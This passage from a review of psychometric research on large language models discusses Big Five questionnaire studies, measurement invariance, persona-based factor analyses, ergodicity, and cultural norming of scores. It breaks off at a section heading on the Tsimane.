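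Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated runs agreed closely. A classifier trained on the answers identified which model had produced a new run with 81–83% accuracy (guessing would give 11%). When it was trained on one language and tested on the other, the best accuracies were 73% and 78%, so some of each model's pattern survived translation.

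A model can be recognisable without having a trait. The classifier was right 67–78% of the time when its only input was which items a model had failed to answer, and a stable response bias could also identify a model. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of human questionnaires for models remains provisional.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for stable differences between models that response bias can't explain. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. They then split the variation in ratings into four parts: what the models' ratings had in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. A model that rates every word as very exciting contributes only to the second part, while one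 that rates "thunder" as unusually exciting and "parade" as unusually dull contributes to the third.

Particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests one gender. In simulations without such reactions, the figure never exceeded 0.033%. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings.

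This is good evidence that models differ in stable ways that a general tendency to answer high or low can't explain. It also suggests that the weak trait differences Meyer and colleagues found partly reflect the questionnaires they used. But the stable differences are in how models rate single words, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict anything else the models do or persist when the words appear in context.

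## Measurement invariance between people and language models

Even if language models differ from one another in stable ways, their scores may not be comparable with people's. Suppose a model scores 3.8 for extraversion and the average person scores 3.4. The model's higher score indicates greater extraversion only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that extraversion relates to answers in the same way for both.

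A bathroom scale can violate measurement invariance in several ways. Suppose two groups of people use a scale that is accurate for the first group. If everyone in the second group keeps their shoes on, the scale might read 2 kg too high for them. It would still correctly show a 5 kg difference between two of them, but it would overstate the group's average weight. If the scale instead added 10% to the second group's readings, a 5 kg difference would appear as 5.5 kg. And if their readings depended on how hard they stepped onto the scale, it wouldn't be measuring their weight.

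### Three levels of invariance

Questionnaire items can go wrong in the same ways. The standard factor model describes respondent i's answer to item j as:

xᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The intercept τ is the average answer of respondents with a trait level of 0, the loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is random error.

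For example, people's answers to the item "I like parties", on a scale from 1 to 5, might follow 3 + 0.8θ, where θ is extraversion in standard deviations from the human average. If post-training makes language models sound enthusiastic about everything, their intercept might be 3.6 instead of 3. A model as extraverted as the average person would then answer 3.6, and a researcher using the human equation would place it 0.75 standard deviations above average (0.6/0.8). If models had the human intercept of 3 but a loading of 0.2 instead of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average would answer 3.4 and seem to be only half a standard deviation above it.

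Each level of invariance allows more comparisons than the one before:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items depend on the same traits in both groups. Researchers can say that the questionnaire has the same structure in both, but they can't yet compare any numbers.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal. Researchers can compare how strongly the trait is related to other things in each group.
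- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too. Only now can researchers compare the groups' averages.

Researchers test these levels by fitting the factor model to both groups, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. A level fails if forcing equality makes the fit much worse. Under a common rule, the comparative fit index (CFI) should fall by no more than .01 at each step. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applies this rule. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares many countries, allows a drop of .02 for the loadings.

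*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests measurement invariance between simulated men and women whose answers came from a language model. The CFI was .954 with only the structure held equal, .953 with the loadings also held equal, and .932 with the intercepts held equal as well. The first change is small enough to support equal loadings, but the drop of .021 after the intercepts were held equal makes it unsafe to compare the average scores of the simulated men and women.

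### Models answering as different people

The comparison between people and models usually fails at an earlier stage. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, but the models' answers varied too little between runs, so the researchers had each model answer as 100 fictional people, using persona prompts made of a few short statements such as "I love to hike".

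In people, items that measure the same Big Five trait group together, with the reverse-keyed items in the opposite direction. None of the three models produced this pattern, whether they answered all the items in one conversation or each item in a new one. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

The table shows reliability and fit, with the result for one conversation before the slash and for separate conversations after it. The last three columns are CFI values, for which .95 is the usual threshold.

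| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 / .85 | .49 / .47 | .61 / .46 | .32 / .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 / .70 | .74 / .51 | .39 / .39 | .36 / .24 |
| GPT-4 | .92 / .90 | .78 / .74 | .55 / .50 | .58 / .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Sühr and colleagues found evidence against configural invariance, so they couldn't test for equal loadings or intercepts. Such a test makes sense only if the factor model fits each group reasonably well.

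The fit figures are weaker evidence against the language models than they seem. People's answers also miss the threshold in every column, and with one factor per trait GPT-4 (.78) did about as well as people (.79). GPT-4's fall from .78 to .55 in the facets column, which seems to separate it clearly from people, is odd because a factor model with three correlated facets includes the one-factor model as a special case and so should fit about as well or better. Perhaps the analysis treated the facets as unrelated, in which case the human figure, from Soto and John, isn't a fair comparison. The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

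The sample was also small for a 60-item questionnaire, which by itself lowers the fit. A love of hiking is a poor indicator of how anxious or tidy someone is. If the personas hardly differed in the five traits, five factors could not have appeared, however well the models played their personas.

The stronger evidence comes from adding a factor for the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. When Soto and John did this with people's answers, the fit became acceptable or nearly so, but when Sühr and colleagues tried it with language models' answers, the software couldn't find a solution in any setting.

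Newer models with more information about each person do better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models details about real people, including their earlier survey answers, and had the models fill in a Big Five questionnaire as those people. They checked whether the items formed the same groups as in the people's own answers. Gemma 4 produced the five expected groups no matter how much information it had. Three other models did so with some kinds of information, and most of the remaining comparisons matched in part.

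Gemma succeeded even when the prompts contained only demographic details, which reveal little about anyone's personality. So the five groups must have come largely from what the model had learned about which descriptions go together. A familiar factor structure is therefore weak evidence that a simulated person resembles the real one.

None of the comparisons reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had different loadings for people than for their simulated versions, and the simulated loadings were often stronger. This fits the earlier finding that models exaggerate the correlations in human answers. A researcher could say that both sets of answers have a similar overall structure, but couldn't safely compare the size of any effect.

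### Repeated runs without personas

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compares questionnaire answers from 365 people in the UK with answers from three GPT models that were not given personas. Each model produced about 400 sets of answers at varying temperatures. The people and the models completed the HEXACO-60, which measures honesty-humility alongside five traits similar to the Big Five, and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

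The HEXACO's six-factor model fitted people's answers only moderately (CFI .75). When the researchers looked for factors without assuming six, they found seven, most of which made sense. The six-factor analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse its data at all. The factors they found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, as a response bias would produce.

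GPT-3.5's scores on four dark traits look more like the result of one answering habit than of four separate traits. All four rose with its honesty-humility scores, with nearly identical correlations of .40 or .41, whereas in people those correlations were negative, between −.33 and −.57. The average scores alone might alarm anyone deciding whether to deploy the model, because it scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting its way.

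GPT-4's correlations were in the expected direction (about −.23), so a researcher who checked only those would have counted them as evidence of validity, even though the test items didn't form the intended traits. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar problem with tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. The tests correlated with one another as theory predicts, but the scores didn't reflect how the models behaved in other tasks.

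Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in the models, but their design can't establish this because repeated runs of one model may differ only through random sampling. If the model's trait level is the same in every run, a factor analysis has no variation in the trait to detect. A factor analysis of a hundred copies of one person's answers, each with a few random changes, wouldn't show five factors either.

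### The test of 244 models

Comparing different models avoids that problem, although researchers disagree about what counts as a sample of models. The largest such test, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), examined whether Big Five questionnaires describe language models appropriately, whether the scores distinguish one model from another, and whether models' answers have the same internal structure as people's.

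One study first examined the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items weren't suitable enough for language models, but that items adapted for models could reach a sufficient standard. Adapting the items improves the questionnaires for models but makes comparison with people harder. If people answer "I like parties" and models answer a reworded version, researchers can't assume that the two items have the same intercept.

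Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, so knowing which model gave a score does very little to help predict it. Some models could still differ noticeably, because the share depends on what else varied in the data. After removing response bias, Meyer and colleagues also found that models' trait estimates were close together.

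Four of the five traits also failed to stay separate, with correlations of at least .92 between them. Two scores that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance (.92 squared), so a high score on one of these traits adds little information to a high score on another. A company that described its model as agreeable, conscientious and open might be reporting the same result three times.

In their comparison of models before and after post-training, post-training moved scores toward socially desirable traits, which suggests a possible explanation for the merging. If models differ mainly in how flatteringly they have learned to describe themselves, their scores on every desirable trait will rise and fall together. A more general response bias could also explain the merging.

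Other evidence points the same way. When *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) applied a 30-item version of the BFI-2 to conversational agents, the first of five factors mixed items on extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness, and seven items belonged to no factor. The study gives its small sample as a possible reason for part of the failure. *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), from the same team as the 244-model test, had also argued on conceptual grounds that models' answers do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

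### What models' answers have in common

If the Big Five don't organise models' answers, some other dimension may. In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models from 16 providers 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, moral reasoning, mental health and styles of thinking, and looked for the main way the models differ.

They factor-analysed each questionnaire separately and took each model's score on the first factor, which gave a table of 50 models by 45 scores. In a principal components analysis of this table, the first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for only 12.0%. The first component had vivid mental imagery, bodily awareness, empathy, a search for meaning and trouble controlling emotions at one end, and impulsivity and sensation-seeking at the other.

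Plisiecki and colleagues interpreted the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience, and called it the Pinocchio Axis. To test this, they also had the models answer as a typical human would. For each item they calculated:

π = variance between models answering as themselves / variance between models answering as a typical human

An item such as "I often see pictures in my mind" should have a high π, because models disagree about whether they have mental images but agree that people do. Items with a high π did have somewhat stronger loadings when models answered as themselves, and those loadings tended to weaken when the models answered as people (π correlated −.215 with the change in loading). The relation is statistically clear but modest.

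The 47.1% also needs careful interpretation because it describes variance in the first factors only. A questionnaire's first factor is by design the direction in which the models differ most, so any influence that affects many questionnaires, such as a willingness to claim feelings, will dominate a table made only of first factors. Some of those factors are based on very little data. For one questionnaire on coping, only two of the 50 models answered every item.

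The paper's revised version, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, describes the common dimension more cautiously, as a mix of willingness to claim experience and social desirability. Social desirability is consistent with the merged traits in the 244-model test. Neither component requires a model to have experiences, since the scores show only what it claims.

### The case for abandoning human tests

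Some researchers want to stop giving human tests to AI and build new ones instead. The argument has three premises:

1. Psychologists calibrate a test on a human population, and its scores keep their usual meaning only where that calibration holds.
2. Nobody has shown that it holds for language models, and most attempts to check have failed.
3. The attributes that distinguish people may not be the ones that distinguish models.

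The first premise is the point of measurement invariance. One objection to the second is that human data often fail the same checks. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang et al., 2025) cites research in which the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below .90 across countries. In *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026), a one-factor model of ten openness items had a CFI of only .658 in 10,000 people, although alpha was .80. Psychologists would have to give up many of their own questionnaires if they applied the .95 standard to them.

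This is a good reason not to reject a questionnaire for models because of one fit index, but it doesn't make the scores of people and models comparable. If a factor model fits badly in both groups, researchers have less reason to compare their averages. The failures also differ. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content largely repairs the fit in people, but it didn't for the models Sühr and colleagues tested.

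Bai and colleagues also point out that full invariance is often unnecessary. In a study of 12 East Asian and Northern European countries, researchers let some parameters differ between countries and could still make meaningful comparisons. This is called partial invariance. If three of twelve extraversion items work differently in two groups, the other nine can link the groups' scores, as long as there is good reason to think those nine work the same way in both.

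There may not be enough such items for language models, because response bias can distort their answers to every item. On a balanced questionnaire the distortions cancel, so total scores could be comparable between models and people even if no single item is. But this requires response bias to be the only difference between them, and the merged traits suggest it isn't.

The replies are strongest where a model is supposed to imitate people. Bai and colleagues consider only such simulations, for which a human questionnaire is the right measure because the goal is to reproduce human answers. They would rather track whether simulations are improving than ask whether they pass a strict test. For example, they would check whether simulated personalities change with age as people's do. This is sensible for developers, but a social scientist who wants to replace human respondents with simulated ones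 still needs to know whether the simulated averages are right.

The third premise is plausible, but failed invariance doesn't imply that models have no dispositions. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compares this mistake to using one culture's questionnaire in another and concluding, when it fails, that people there have no stable traits. The failure shows only that the borrowed traits may be the wrong ones to look for.

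A 48-item questionnaire built from patterns in models' own answers supports this. It splits the Pinocchio Axis into two scales. One measures claims that assistants usually learn to avoid, such as distress or a desire for power, and the other measures warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. In 41 models, three versions of the questionnaire with no wording in common agreed well on the same scale (.84 on average) and much less across scales (.27). Scores from the same items eight months apart correlated at .93.

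Post-training also affected the scales differently. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training. Scores for warmth and meaning rose in 62 of them, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for distress and similar claims hardly changed on average (.04), though they rose or fell sharply in some developers' models. The models that claimed the least distress for themselves endorsed distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when answering as a person.

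So models can have stable patterns that the Big Five don't capture. But these are patterns in how models describe themselves, and Contreras's questionnaire for models was also highly consistent yet barely predicted behaviour. A test made for AI still needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues warn in their review of the field that constructs made for models may depend on the tools, tasks and models used to find them.

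A new test still needs to be checked for invariance. The two scales are entangled in models with only pretraining and separate after post-training, so the questionnaire's structure differs even between two versions of one model. Plisiecki and colleagues accept that different training methods could produce different dimensions. Researchers using the questionnaire to compare developers would first have to show that it works the same way for each developer's models.

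## Differences between people and structure within one model

A questionnaire could work the same way for every developer's models and still describe only how those models differ from one another. The Big Five likewise describe only how people differ. Soto and John collected one set of answers from each of 1,000 volunteers, and their five dimensions summarize which answers varied together across people. Anything all the volunteers had to the same degree, such as a need for sleep, couldn't have appeared as a dimension, however strongly it affected them.

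### What a trait explains

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the usual evidence about intelligence, many people's test scores on one occasion, supports only claims about differences between people. An example is the claim that Einstein outscores another man, John, because Einstein is more intelligent. The claim that Einstein couldn't have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence seems to be about what went on in his head, which this evidence can't establish. A cause has to vary along with its effect, and the standard factor model treats each person's trait level as a constant.

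Borsboom and colleagues argue that even the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent compares different people, because all we can picture is someone like John taking the test instead. With height, a single person can move along the same dimension that separates people, since Einstein in platform shoes could reach the same shelf as a taller person, but nobody has shown this for intelligence.

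They also imagine Einstein answering a test item that asks what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no further step at which intelligence acts. Two equally intelligent people may also fail the same item for different reasons, one because of poor memory and the other because of trouble picturing shapes.

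Weinberger objected that a cause of test scores must act within the person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models of what causes test scores. The objection has some force, since a difference between two people's scores must come from something that happened in each of them. The 2003 paper accepts this, but holds that different processes in different people can produce the same dimension.

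The paper describes simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues which show that a group analysis can hide such variety. The simulated people had different structures, so that one person's answers followed a single factor, another's followed two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the group's data from any single point in time very well.

### Ergodicity

Molenaar brought the mathematical idea of ergodicity into psychology in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). A process is ergodic if the structure found across individuals also holds within one individual over time. This requires two conditions:

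1. All individuals follow the same dynamics, so that one person's history looks statistically like anyone else's.
2. The dynamics are stable over time, with no drift in the average or the spread.

According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, Molenaar argued that psychological processes are extremely unlikely to meet both conditions, and that psychometrics is therefore incomplete without the scientific study of individuals. Stable traits break the first condition by definition, because two people who differ lastingly in extraversion have different averages, so their histories don't look alike.

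A standard example, from Hamaker, is typing. Faster typists make fewer errors because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. The table gives invented figures for three typists, with speed in words per minute followed by errors per page.

| Typist | Slow day | Normal day | Fast day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30, 8 errors | 40, 10 errors | 50, 12 errors | 40, 10 errors |
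| Intermediate | 50, 5 errors | 60, 7 errors | 70, 9 errors | 60, 7 errors |
| Expert | 70, 2 errors | 80, 4 errors | 90, 6 errors | 80, 4 errors |

Typists who average 10 more words per minute than others make 1.5 fewer errors on average, but each typist makes two more errors when typing 10 words per minute faster. A teacher who used the first figure to advise a beginner to speed up would cause the beginner to make more errors.

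A researcher who observes many such typists once each gets a mixture of the two relations. In terms of covariance, which is a correlation before rescaling:

covariance in the snapshot = covariance of people's averages + average covariance within people

Here that is −40 + 13.3 = −26.7. In the snapshot, faster typing goes with fewer errors, but this isn't true of any individual typist. A factor analysis of questionnaires starts from snapshots like this one.

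### How far people depart from the group

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the gap between group and individual results in six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In one, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers correlated each person's ratings across about 130 surveys. From the same data, they also made 78 snapshots of the group, each combining one survey from every person.

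The table shows five of their nine comparisons, with standard deviations in brackets. The first three come from this study, and the other two from separate samples.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation within people | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
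| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.35 (.22) | −.39 (.08) |
| Positive and negative mood in depressed patients | −.33 (.28) | −.26 (.07) |

Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons. But in all nine, the standard deviation of individuals' correlations was 2.1 to 4 times that of the snapshots' correlations (the paper describes this as a difference in variance). Chance can't explain most of the spread. If everyone had the same true correlation of .47, estimates from 130 independent surveys per person would have a standard deviation of only about .07, not the observed .23. The difference in spread remained when the researchers removed the carry-over from one survey to the next.

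A correlation across a group may not hold for every person in it. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that fear and avoidance were positively correlated across the group at every time point, but were unrelated in some individuals and negatively correlated in a few. Those few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

These studies covered mood and heart rate. For the Big Five, Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf, which found that the structure within individuals differed substantially from the structure across them.

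### Four candidates for the individual

A factor analysis starts from a table with a column for each item and a row for each respondent. In human research, each row represents a person. Researchers who study language models have to decide what each row represents, and they have at least four options. The first is a model's weights, also called parameters.

| Each row is | What stays fixed | What the factors describe |
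|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | The prompt | How models differ |
| A conversation | The weights | How earlier text changes one model's answers |
| A persona | The weights | Which answers go together when one model portrays people |
| A sampled answer to each item | The weights and the prompt | Chance variation in one model's output |

The correlation between items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" may depend on whether it is computed across models or across personas. Meyer and colleagues found that answers to the two kinds of item rise together across models because of response bias. A capable model answering as different personas will probably produce a negative correlation, because descriptions of worriers rarely say that they keep their cool.

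Across repeated samples of the same prompt, the expected correlation between answers to two items is zero if each item has its own conversation, because the software picks the answers independently. If both items are in one conversation, the first answer can affect the second. Changing the temperature between runs can also create a correlation. A higher temperature makes the options more equally likely, which pulls the average answer to every item toward the middle of the scale. A factor that appears in such data may reflect the temperature setting rather than a trait.

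A conversation is the closest of the four to a person followed over time, because earlier events affect later answers, which breaks the second condition for ergodicity. In Salecha and Eichstaedt's study, for example, models gave more flattering answers after about five questions. Across new conversations, a fixed version of a model meets that condition better than any person does, since nothing carries over. The first condition is still a problem because models react differently to the same change. In the PERSIST experiments, keeping earlier answers in view made small models less consistent and larger ones more consistent.

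None of the four units suits every purpose. A company choosing between models needs to compare weights, while a social scientist simulating a survey needs personas. Collecting data on one unit and drawing conclusions about another is a mistake.

### Valid scores from 1,250 personas

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested whether personality scores for models are valid. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity. Each prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to garden. I like photography." The researchers combined the 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 profiles per model. The models answered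 each item separately.

The best models did very well. Alpha for Flan-PaLM 62B, a post-trained Google model, was mostly in the mid to high .90s. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated .90 on average, about .5 higher than the correlations between different traits. The study's standard for discriminant validity was a gap of .40, which only five of the 18 models reached. Models with only pretraining failed almost completely. In all three sizes of Llama 2, for example, scores on the two questionnaires were essentially uncorrelated.

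Serapio-García and colleagues say they needed the self-descriptions to create variation, since a single score per model can't be correlated with anything. They also preferred using self-descriptions to repeated sampling. But this makes the correlations across personas, so they show that if a description leads the model to give extraverted answers on one questionnaire, it usually does the same on the other.

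Some of the descriptions include lines that nearly state a trait, such as "I'm usually very shy", "I'm a happy person" and "People notice how organized I am". The 1,250 profiles also use only 50 descriptions, each in 25 wordings, so they contain much less variety than 1,250 people.

Suppose a novelist filled in the questionnaires as each of fifty characters. The answers might be highly reliable and separate neatly into five traits. This would be good evidence that the novelist understands how people differ, but it wouldn't measure the novelist's own extraversion. In the same way, the study shows structure in how models portray people. That structure is in the model in one sense, because the weights must store which descriptions go together, but it isn't evidence that the model itself has the five traits.

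The differences between models fit this interpretation, because the larger, post-trained models that did best are also better at following an instruction to match a description. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language comprehension help models emulate personality.

Their test of behaviour has the same limit. They used 104 adjectives to set each trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and had four models write social media posts under the same prompts. An automated tool's ratings of the personality in the posts correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier human research. But the prompt determined both the scores and the posts. If a prompt makes a model answer as an extremely anxious person and then write as one, the two will agree whatever the model does without the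 prompt. The people in the earlier research hadn't been told what personality to show, so .38 is a poor benchmark.

The claims in the 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, mostly fit this reading. They cover some models "under specific prompting configurations", and the abstract describes models as mimicking human traits. The preprint goes too far in one place by treating test answers as accurate measures of a model's latent personality.

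### Moving one model along a dimension

Platform shoes would change Einstein's height, so height is a property of Einstein and not only a difference between him and other people. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for something similar with personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of short texts describing opposite reactions to the same situation. They then looked for patterns that responded to one kind of reaction and not the other.

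The pattern chosen for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the highly conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. Rewording the texts changed these counts to 349 and 20, so the pattern doesn't depend on particular words. Strengthening or weakening the chosen patterns moved the model's advice in realistic situations toward one end of the trait or the other. It also changed the model's performance on separate social tasks.

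This is better evidence about a single model than any correlation across personas, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed. But they searched for the Big Five traits one at a time, so they couldn't have discovered whether three or eight dimensions describe the model's behaviour better than five. The texts also described how people react, so the patterns may be part of the model's knowledge of conscientious people, which a persona prompt could also activate.

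### Individuality without personas

Kriegmair and Wulff collected word ratings from ten open models without using personas, so their unit of analysis is the set of weights. Their method separates a model's distinctive pattern of word ratings from its general bias and from the pattern that all the models share.

Suppose one model rates "thunder" 7 for excitement and "parade" 4, and another rates them 5 and 6. Both models average 5.5, so neither has a bias relative to the other. The shared view, which is the average of the two models' ratings for each word, is 6 for "thunder" and 5 for "parade". The first model's particular reactions are +1 and −1, and the second's are −1 and +1. A questionnaire scored by adding up the two ratings would show no difference between the models, although their ratings differ for both words.

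A trait score adds up responses to many items, so it can miss stable differences that appear only in reactions to particular items. The shared view accounted for 32.1% of the variation, only about twice as much as reactions to particular items did. Bias was notably large in ratings of how moral a word is.

Each model also has some internal structure, because its peculiarities are related across scales. A model's own reactions on the other scales predicted 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation as other models' reactions did, though the ratio alone doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. The "particular" part of a rating also depends on the comparison group, so adding ten more models would change what counts as unusual.

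### Six features of personality

In the March 2026 paper *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues checked published research on language models against each of six features that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits.

| Feature | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors | Some models' answers are internally consistent | Answers change with the test format |
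| Stability over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | One study found limited stability, and few report retest coefficients |
| Consistency across situations | Fixed weights could produce a stable core | Scores shift with prompts, personas and conversation partners |
| Differences between individuals | Some studies find different profiles | Most models give the same socially desirable answers |
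| Relevance to behaviour | Persona prompts change posts, essays and risk-taking | Self-reports often fail to predict behaviour |
| Useful summary of behaviour | None cited | Many items don't apply to models, and models often refuse them |

They conclude that models fully meet none of the six, so Big Five tests don't measure anything in them equivalent to human personality. The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the failures depend on what counts as the individual. If an actor answers a questionnaire as Hamlet and then as Falstaff, nobody takes the difference as evidence that the actor lacks a stable personality. Likewise, answers that change with an assigned persona are evidence of inconsistency only if we count the model's weights as the individual and the persona as one of its situations. Changes caused by rewording a question or reordering the options are harder to explain this way.

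The first feature is a demanding standard. Models fail it, but psychologists haven't shown that human traits meet it either. If Borsboom and colleagues are right, studies of differences between people haven't shown that the Big Five are internal causes of anyone's behaviour.

### When a profile of one model is warranted

A profile that compares one model with others doesn't require ergodicity. A company might want to know whether one assistant is more guarded than most, just as an employer might ask whether an applicant is more conscientious than most. The profile should name the exact version and any standing instructions, because a change in either could change the scores. The dimension has to distinguish among models from many unrelated families after researchers remove response bias, and the scores have to hold across new conversations and wordings. The scores also have to predict what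 the model does for users when nobody has assigned it a persona. Contreras's questionnaire gave very stable scores for models from 17 developers, but those scores didn't predict this behavior.

Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking for stable characteristics in a model's style, its ability to adapt and how strictly it follows instructions. Researchers can measure such habits directly, for instance by counting how often a model refuses ambiguous requests. A profile based on these counts is justified for the kinds of requests sampled, even if no underlying trait explains the counts.

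Researchers need evidence from within a model to claim that guardedness makes it refuse. They would have to keep the weights fixed, vary the situation, and find that refusals, warnings and hedges rise and fall together, then change an internal pattern and show that all three change with it. If the three behaviours rise and fall together in one model but not in another, a guardedness score could still rank the two models, but it wouldn't explain the refusals of both.

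## Western samples and cultural specificity

A total of 13 out of 15 on an extraversion questionnaire is neither high nor low until someone compares it with other people's totals. Psychologists make this comparison by norming the questionnaire. They give it to a reference sample, then use the sample's mean μ and standard deviation σ to convert a raw score x into a standardized one:

z = (x − μ) / σ

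If scores in a sample are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a total of 13 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and higher than about 93% of the sample. If the mean is 12 instead, the same total is higher than only about 69%.

Psychologists have mostly drawn their samples from a small part of humanity. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) criticized broad claims about human psychology that rested entirely on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, many of them American undergraduates. Its more controversial claim, according to Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), was that WEIRD people are often outliers, for example in visual perception, fairness and cooperation.

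A questionnaire developed with Western samples may measure the same construct everywhere but have norms that don't represent other populations. Researchers can fix this by collecting norms from more representative samples. But if the construct doesn't exist in the same form elsewhere, new norms won't help.

### One score against three national norms

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist, putting family and authority first) to 5 (individualist). The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their values, and Jeripity Venkata rescaled its answers to the same range for comparison.

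Suppose a piece of advice scores 3.8. The national means below come from the study, which gives no standard deviations, so the last two columns assume a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each country.

| Norm | National mean | Difference | z | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.52 | +0.28 | 0.35 | 64th |
| Japan | 4.07 | −0.27 | −0.34 | 37th |
| Nigeria | 1.94 | +1.86 | 2.33 | 99th |

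A researcher with only American norms would call the model's advice mildly individualist, but the same advice is mildly collectivist by Japanese norms and extremely individualist by Nigerian norms. Psychologists can usually compare a person with others from the same country, but a model doesn't belong to any one population. The right norms depend on the purpose, so someone studying advice to Nigerian users needs Nigerian norms.

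On average, the models' advice scored 0.76 points above the survey values for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes the negative gap to outdated stereotypes of Japanese people, but models that ignored nationality could produce the same pattern. For example, advice that scored 3.8 for every country would fall below the national mean only in Japan, because the other nine means are 3.52 or lower.

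The overall gap is also less certain than the differences between countries. If the language-model judges rate all advice half a point too high, every country's gap is half a point too large, but those differences don't change.

A larger reference sample doesn't remove these problems. Shao and colleagues compared nine models with 603,322 people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online. The models generally scored higher on every trait except extraversion, and the differences were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. A sample this large gives very precise averages, but people who take personality tests online may not be typical of any country. Shao and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive and don't assume that the scores mean the same thing for models and people.

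### The Big Five among the Tsimane

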